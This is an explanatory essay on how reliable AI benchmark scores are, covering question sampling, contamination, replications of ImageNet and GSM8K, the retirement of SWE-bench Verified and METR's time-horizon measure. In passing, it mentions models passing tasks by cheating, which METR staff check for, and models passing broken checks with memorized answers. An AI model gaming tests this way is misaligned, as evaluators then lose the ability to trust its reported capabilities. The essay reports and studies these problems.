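According to *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), OpenAI chose the questions in SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 struggled with them. A typical question asks when the Colombian municipality of Sonsón was founded. The natural description of the population, "short factual questions with one stable answer", also covers many questions that those two models found easy, so they would probably score higher on a fair sample of that population.

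These tests are not unusual. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 7.0 per cent relied on random sampling alone, while 12.3 per cent used only readily available material. Nearly half selected at least some questions by a rule, as GPQA-Diamond does.

Even careful question writers don't sample at random. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, suspects that they usually write their best questions first, so later ones are weaker, belong less clearly to the subject, and start to fall into subgroups. Sometimes there is no larger population to sample from. McDonald gives the example of a test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies, which can have only nine questions. Haydn's 104 symphonies might just pass for an unlimited supply, and arithmetic and vocabulary come much closer.

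Questions that come in groups break the assumption of independence. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

There is a formula to account for grouping, but none for an unrepresentative choice of questions, and the mixed model only partly solves this problem. If all the questions depend on the same ability, a biased selection may still give a fair estimate of that ability, and McDonald points out that testers can check whether a set of items fits a single factor. But estimating generalized accuracy also requires the right mix of difficulties. In the example above, an AI model with ability 2 scores 88 per cent on middling questions and 50 per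 cent on hard ones, so a filter that keeps mainly the hard ones lowers the estimated accuracy however well the mixed model fits.

Metrologists would call part of this definitional uncertainty, because "questions similar to those in the benchmark" describes a measurand loosely. The ±5.6 points cover random variation in which questions were drawn, but not the vagueness of "similar". The phrase also refers to the test set itself, so it can't define the population independently.

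ASSERT (2026), a system that generates its own test conversations for auditing AI products, comes with a warning that more conversations reduce uncertainty only for the population that the audit's design produces. A claim about real customers needs a separate argument connecting those customers to the audit. The generator may also produce too many of the situations that are easiest to construct.

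Other researchers who build on NIST's distinction or use similar models think the population should include more than questions. Messing adds the wording of the prompt and the choice of *judge*, an AI model that marks the answers. Uncertainty from these choices doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows, so a long test can have a narrow interval around the wrong value. On a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a judge, the prompt terms accounted for only 2.7 per cent. NIST's focus on questions therefore suits multiple-choice tests better than tests that need a judge.

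For AI agents, which work through a task with software tools, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. The mixed model includes terms for how an AI model's performance depends on the benchmark and on the harness, since both can change a ranking even when average abilities stay the same. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies generalizability theory to leaderboards and treats the contributor who submitted each result as a possible source of variation.

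The AI models are a sample too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) accepts NIST's distinction but cites simulations in which estimates of difficulty and rank became unstable when the models were few or closely related. Twenty-two models is a small sample, and leading models may resemble each other because their developers use similar data and methods.

The assumption that the questions are a random sample is at least testable. If a second team drew another 198 questions from the same population, the model that always repeats its answers should again score about 80 per cent. Both scores now contain the luck of the draw, so the standard uncertainty of their difference is

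√(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.0 points

and 95 per cent of such pairs should differ by less than 7.9 points. A score of 68 per cent on the new set would mean that the two sets probably do not represent the same population, or that the model had seen the original questions in training. Researchers have built new test sets for images and school mathematics to make this kind of check.

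## Rebuilding a test set from the same description: ImageNet and grade-school mathematics

The best-known attempt to build the same test twice involves ImageNet, a collection of photographs that image-recognition programs sort into classes such as "goldfish" or "throne". By 2019, researchers had been tuning their programs against the same test images for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images following the original procedure and ran existing programs on them.

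They kept as much of the procedure as they could, but with new photographs and different people judging them. The photographs again came from Flickr, a photo-sharing website, through similar searches, and had been uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, again looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected the ones that showed the right object, using instructions that closely followed the original ones.

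Every program did worse on the new images:

| Program | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

If both test sets were random samples from one population, a program's two scores would both estimate its accuracy on that population and should differ by about one percentage point. The actual drop in accuracy equaled roughly five years of progress in the field.

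The obvious suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted the programs to the old test images. In that case the newest programs, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. Across all the programs, the new score was close to

new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

so two programs that were 10 points apart on the old test were about 11 points apart on the new one. The ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a test with much smaller images, and there the best program lost 3 points while the weakest lost more than 12.

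A uniform shift in difficulty explains this pattern better. In a model like NIST's mixed model, making every image harder by the same amount lowers all the scores but keeps their order. When the scores are converted to positions on a bell curve, the five drops in the table are all between 0.31 and 0.36 standard deviations, so a single shift accounts for nearly all of each drop.

### How often the workers clicked

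The new images were harder even though they came from the same source as the originals and were chosen in the same way. Recht and colleagues traced much of this effect to *selection frequency*, the fraction of workers who select an image when asked for its class. Nearly all workers would select a clear photograph of a throne on an empty stage, but fewer would select one of a throne half hidden behind a crowd.

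From the same pool of candidates, they put together three test sets that differed only in the rule for using this number:

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the spread of frequencies in the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

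The images in all three sets have correct labels, and on average more than 70 per cent of the workers agreed with those labels. Yet the choice of rule changed the scores by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best neural network and the weakest one after AlexNet.

ImageNet consists of images that a "convincing majority" of workers selected. All three new sets arguably fit that description, so the description did not determine how hard the test would be. It left out something important, like the temperature of the steel rod, and nobody could have known this until someone tried to follow it again.

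### A bias in the replication itself

The drop of 11.8 points was still odd, because it came from the set whose selection frequencies appeared to match those of the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the frequencies did not actually match.

Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time, about one in a thousand. Their ten results match those of the rigged coins, but they are still fair coins, and another ten flips would show it.

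The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, but the new candidates came from a pool with many poor images. A candidate that eight out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely than an original image with the same score to be a mediocre image that had scored well by chance. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model. With their example settings and ten workers per image, the "matched" set behaves like a mixture in which 71 per cent of the images have the intended quality and 29 per cent are no better than the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers per image, the share no better than the pool falls to 9 per cent.

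They then showed each image to 40 new workers. In the first study, the new images had looked slightly better than the originals, with an average frequency of 73 per cent against 71. In the new measurement, the average was 80.7 per cent for the new images and 85.2 for the originals.

Adjusting the accuracies for these better estimates cut the gap between the two tests from 11.7 to 5.7 points. The 5.7 figure still has some of the same bias, because estimates from even 40 workers are somewhat noisy. A standard correction for small samples reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a full statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from how the replication matched its images.

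The exact split depends on that model, but the bias is hard to doubt. It also appears in the first study's data, where using five workers per image instead of ten widened the gap from 12 to 14 points. The remaining 3.6 points could come from tuning to the old test or from another difference between the images.

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the change from 71 to 85 per cent for the original images to changes in how they ran the task, such as admitting only workers with a good record. A third team that used such workers and aimed for the published figure of 71 per cent would have built a much harder test than the original. Recht and colleagues avoided this mistake by mixing original images into every grid, so that the same workers judged both old and new images and the old ones served as a kind of transfer standard.

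As with PTB's silicon spheres, part of the disagreement came from a correctable error in one realization. PTB could use a physical theory of how x-rays scatter to look for its error, but nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a photograph hard to classify.

### Contamination and a thousand new sums

Language models may also have seen a published test's questions and answers during training, because they learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Researchers call this *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains that the test's own files can end up in the training data, or the questions can arrive through blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions. Some developers also train on test questions deliberately to rank higher on a leaderboard.

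A contaminated model can recall the answer to a question it couldn't have worked out. Its test score rises, even though it may be no better at answering new questions of the same kind.

GSM8K is a popular test made up of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical problem, James sends 3-page letters to two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new human-written problems, to find out how much contamination had inflated GSM8K scores.

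The new problems, like the old ones, needed only the four basic operations and had positive whole numbers as answers. The number of steps per problem followed the same distribution in both sets. The writers used no AI models. Each of them saw three GSM8K problems as examples, so they did not work from a description alone.

They wrote 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the answer, and 1,419 passed this check. Another review left 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones, and models find large numbers harder, so Zhang and colleagues dropped another 170 to even this out.

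They also tested whether the two sets really were alike:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20.
- In 15 minutes, people solved 4.4 new problems on average and 4.1 old ones.
- Two language models trained on text from before GSM8K did about equally well on both.

The last check is the best in principle, because those two models can't have seen the old problems. But both were weak at mathematics, so a modest difference in difficulty might not have shown up in their scores.

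Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models did worse, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, dropped little or not at all. On 1,205 problems, a model that gets 80 per cent right has a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±2.3 points, so a small drop in one model could be due to chance, but a drop across a whole family of models is harder to attribute to chance.

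Zhang and colleagues also calculated how likely each model was to produce the text of the GSM8K problems word for word. The models more likely to do so tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, which suggests that they had memorized some of the old ones. The relationship was loose, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36.

A model could be contaminated and still reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large, Mistral's biggest model, was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop. Mistral is unlikely to have protected only that model from contamination, so Zhang and colleagues think the model had probably become good enough to solve new problems without relying on memorized ones.

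### Telling contamination from difficulty

ImageNet and GSM1k show two different patterns. A harder test lowers the scores of all models, including those that have never seen the old test. Contamination raises scores on the old test, but only for models that saw its questions. If every model saw them to the same degree, all scores drop by a similar amount on a new test, and contamination looks like an increase in difficulty.

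Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, separate memorization from the difficulty of new wording by using models whose training is known. They compare each model's score on the original wording of a test with its score on a paraphrase. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, even models that had not been trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrase, because the new wording was harder. Treating that drop as evidence of memorization would have led to the false conclusion that these models had memorized the test too.

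They therefore subtract a clean model's drop from every other model's. After this correction, models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions showed an average excess drop of 18.7 points, while models trained only on the practice questions showed none.

Among 47 public models, Xiao and Cheng found little contamination that favoured some models over others. The rankings on original and paraphrased questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that rewording questions changed most models' scores but largely kept their order. But Qwen1.5-110B-Chat had an excess of 16.4 points on GSM8K, and one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places when the ranking used paraphrases.

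Most of these models are from 2023 and 2024, and developers' training methods have changed a great deal since. The check also misses models trained on the paraphrases, which only entirely new questions exposed.

A stable ranking helps someone choose between two models, but it is less useful for judging whether a model is good enough for a job, because that depends on the score itself.

### Making new questions from templates

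A computer can generate new problems from templates faster than people can write them by hand. To build a test called GSM-Symbolic, researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. They reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants, and took this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The numbers in the variants were also larger on average than those in the original questions, which the earlier researchers had denied. Adjusting for this difference removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. Zhang and colleagues had found the same tendency two years earlier, but they had checked for it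 and discarded the surplus.

Templates have another weakness, which is that all variants of a question share its structure. A model that understands one variant usually understands the rest. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what this does to a score by drawing sets of 100 problems over and over and testing a small mathematics model on them:

| Composition of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score, in points |
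|---|---|
| 100 templates, one variant each | 2.7 |
| 50 templates, two variants each | 3.9 |
| 20 templates, five variants each | 6.6 |
| 10 templates, ten variants each | 9.2 |

There is a textbook formula for this loss. If V is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on variants of the same template, then n problems are worth only

n / (1 + (V − 1)ρ)

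independent ones. Qiu puts ρ at about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports the same limit from the other direction. With 100 templates, going from 10 variants of each to 20 reduced the standard error by only 3 per cent.

A computer can therefore produce an endless supply of questions that no model has seen, which makes memorized answers less useful. However, these questions are all variants of the same 100.

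### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a bug report or a request from one of 12 open-source projects, and the project's automated checks determine whether the repair works. OpenAI published the test in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older set and kept the sound ones. It became the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

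One reason was that many of the automated checks were unfair. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the checks fail any repair that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the request. Other checks tested features that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a good model had trouble with, so the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole test. But it still means that about 82 of the test's 500 tasks were faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score roughly 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was already 80.9 per cent.

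The other reason was contamination, since the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording for some of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

The two problems made each other worse. A capable model can work out the answer to a fair task, but when passing the checks requires a name missing from the request, a model that has memorized the original repair has a large advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included the required setting, recalled from the software's release notes.

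OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An AI-assisted review had judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers had judged 34.1 per cent to be broken. Some of the checks were too strict, as before, but others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

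If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model can score at most about 70 per cent from the sound ones. At least 10 points of the 80.3 must therefore come from broken tasks, which the model passed because of lax checks, lucky guesses or memorized answers.

Companies have since released their own tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades a model's code against criteria that open-source maintainers helped write. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from businesses. The table lists each test's best reported score as of the date shown. The scores come from different models.

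| Test | Material | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 public tasks | February 2026 | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks | July 2026 | 80.3% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Open-source projects | October 2026 | 54.6% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | More projects, larger tasks | October 2026 | 45.5% |
| Real-SWE | 10 tasks from private code | September 2026 | 38.8% |

The table can't show that the difference between 80 and 39 per cent is the effect of contamination. GSM1k was an attempt to rebuild GSM8K from the same description, whereas these tests are meant to measure something harder. FrontierCode's score is a weighted mark rather than the share of tasks solved. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so its 95 per cent interval could be as wide as ±30 points.

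Changing the definition of the task can also change how models rank. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0 of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 5.5 fell by 9 points and stayed ahead, while a model called SWE-2 fell by 26 points and dropped from third place to last among six models. ImageNet's ranking had stayed the same with a new set of images, but that replication was designed to keep the task the same.

### Tests that wear out

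Unlike a metal weight, a model can adapt to the standard used to measure it, because a published test can become part of the training data for later models. The closest physical case is probably hardness testing, where every measurement dents the sample.

BIPM protects its platinum-iridium cylinders by using some of them only once every five years, when it compares the others with them. Zhang and colleagues similarly held back a few finished GSM1k problems in case the rest leaked. They kept the test set private, but had to send the other problems to companies' servers to test commercial models. They also promised to publish everything by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95 per cent.

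Keeping a test set private delays contamination but does not rule it out. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level problems, started out uncontaminated, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that any fixed set may leak over time.

The greater drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't check it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, in which the company reported a score of 73.1 per cent on an internal coding test without disclosing what was in it. If a third of those tasks were broken, as in SWE-bench Pro, nobody outside the company could find out. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that covers faults found, hidden requirements and checks for leaks, along with a second score on the cleaner part of the test. Even OpenAI's two audits fall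 short of this, because the company did not publish its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't recalculate old scores without the broken tasks.

Regularly refreshed tests are a compromise. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LiveBench, which frequently replaces its questions with new ones that a computer can mark objectively. If the organizers publish the old questions as they retire them, outsiders can at least check the test afterwards. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the work never ends. Each new edition may also be harder or easier than the one before. ImageNet's scores changed by more than 11 points even though the replicators tried hard to keep them the same.

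Running one set of old models on both editions would help show whether their difficulty differs. A model that its developers no longer change stays the same between the two tests, so it is the closest thing AI has to a metal reference weight. If it never saw the earlier questions, any change in its score beyond sampling error reflects a change in difficulty. However, it is hard to find a model old enough not to have seen those questions but good enough to answer them.

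## METR's time horizon: a defined quantity with a changing set of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has defined a quantity that doesn't depend on any particular test set. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with 50% reliability. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and the model usually finishes several times faster than people do.

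METR reports its result in hours, not in points on a list of questions, so it could in principle replace every task and still measure the same quantity. It revised its tasks in January 2026 and again in November.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come from three collections: RE-Bench, HCAST and SWAA, a set of 66 very short tasks. Together they range from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. The procedure has three steps:

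1. Skilled professionals do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
2. The AI model attempts each task six to eight times. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating.
3. A computer finds the curve that best fits the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths.

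In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Suppose a model passes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the tasks become 16 times longer, so β is 1. This means the odds fall in proportion to task length, and they reach 1:1 at two hours, which is four times half an hour.

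| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 50% horizon is therefore two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

If the 20 per cent came from passing one of five eight-hour tasks, passing one more would raise it to 40 per cent. The fitted curve would then cross 50 per cent at 4.3 hours, more than doubling the horizon.

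METR's tasks also fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. To keep large families from dominating, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so 16 related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

### What the first revision changed

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or the human time of another 53, according to the release notes (METR, 2026). Some of the old tasks had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were unchanged from the original.

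| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that people actually completed for timing | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time of the horizon since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR published old and new values side by side, as metrologists do when they change a scale, and its website still offers both series. These are the seven models for which the release notes list both, in minutes, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

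| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

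Most of the new values lie well inside the old intervals. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. Even so, the new value for the later GPT-4 lies just outside its old interval.

Among the models METR re-estimated, horizons fell for the oldest and rose for the newer ones, which made progress since 2023 look faster. The estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth over three years from about 100-fold to about 330-fold. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Re-estimating those would have required substantial changes to the software that connects the models to the tasks.

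METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, so nobody outside the companies that made them can measure them again. An old model can serve as a reference for later measurements only while somebody keeps it running.

METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon went from 289 to 270 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, while GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria. On the new tasks, the horizons of three models differed by at most three minutes between the programs. METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

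METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better suite. Altering the timings in a Rockwell test likewise changes the quantity being measured.

In March 2026, METR corrected its software, which had been applying an unintended penalty that made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. This was a mistake in carrying out the procedure, like the background error in PTB's x-ray analysis, and METR could fix it without changing what it was measuring.

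### Running out of long tasks

Wide intervals were the first sign of trouble at the top of the range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Version 1.1 helped for a while, lowering the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

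Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

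With so few hard tasks, choices that ought to be minor can matter a great deal. METR's modelling note gives several examples for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out the tasks that are public | Falls to 7.2 hours |
| Pretend the model passed every task under 15 minutes | Falls to 9 hours |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | Falls by 10 to 15% |

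The first row suggests possible contamination, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate. Nearly all the effect came from a few RE-Bench tasks in which the model has to optimize something, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at that.

The second row looks absurd, because better performance gives a shorter 50% horizon. The model occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial for it. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without them the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

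*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tasks, which are meant to extend the range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

A working week is far beyond the old limit of 16 hours. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so for tasks this long METR mainly measures how long people think a task would take, while the definition refers to how long it actually takes them. Replacing the estimates with measured times would be hard, because METR would have to pay professionals to spend a week or more on each task, and some of them would fail.

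### When longer isn't harder

The time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined this using nine existing benchmarks, many of which lacked proper measurements of how long the tasks take people.

Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming, similar to the horizon of about 100 minutes on METR's own tasks. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models often clicked in the wrong place. Tesla's self-driving software was improving too, but its doubling time was about 20 months.

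For some tasks, the time horizon has no useful meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 per cent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 per cent of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its horizon would exceed 1,000 minutes of video, mostly because a question about a long video need not be much harder than one about a short video. Similarly, on SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

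METR therefore leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The rule is sensible, but it means that METR finds horizons only where the idea of a time horizon already works fairly well.

The relationship between human time and difficulty is uneven even within METR's own suite. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

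That may help explain why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much in January. Both versions had horizons of a few minutes, where a small change in measured ability corresponds to a large change in time. It also means that equal ratios of the time horizon needn't be equal steps in ability, whereas 10 metres is to 1 metre as 100 is to 10.

### Whose hours?

A time horizon is expressed in hours of work by a particular group of people. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. People who already knew the code would be faster, as would top engineers, so timing either group instead would shorten the measured horizon.

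The choice of average also matters. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean, which METR uses, is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that switching to the ordinary average would raise human times by about 25 per cent. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, defends METR's choices as reasonable and thinks consistency matters more than any one of them.

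METR has not been entirely consistent in how it treats failed human attempts. In its own suite, it ignores them, because people often gave up for reasons that don't apply to an AI. In its study of other benchmarks, it divided human times by the human success rate where it knew that rate. On one test where people succeeded 72 per cent of the time, this increased the time assigned to every task by 38 per cent.

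METR's task lengths also contain random error. METR finds that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, much as some mediocre photographs looked good by chance when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. METR's rough correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

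Most of these errors affect the trend much less. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) confirmed this from outside METR. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis.

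An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suspects METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and has asked METR for the data to check. Kwa cites a colleague's similar worry about the long tasks that nobody timed. The time horizons of newer models depend most on those tasks, so a bias in their estimated lengths could create or hide an acceleration in the trend.

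### Tidy tasks and office work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Real work is seldom like that. Kwa grants that this design probably overstates what AI can do, since developers can train models on tasks of any kind that a computer can score. METR found that models did worse on its "messier" tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

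The November update includes a few tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon doesn't capture this weakness, but there are too few of these tasks to measure how quickly models are improving at them.

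*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizon with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's account of Naam's analysis, the horizon on internal work at an 80 per cent success rate is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

The comparison is indirect because Naam estimated the METR values from the models' scores on another index. The companies' staff may also know their own code well, in which case a job that takes them 16 minutes would take one of METR's newcomers longer.

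Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. In the worked example above, if a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the model would need to pass eight ninths of the others to reach 80% overall. It passes that share of 15-minute tasks, not 30-minute ones, so the 80% horizon would halve.

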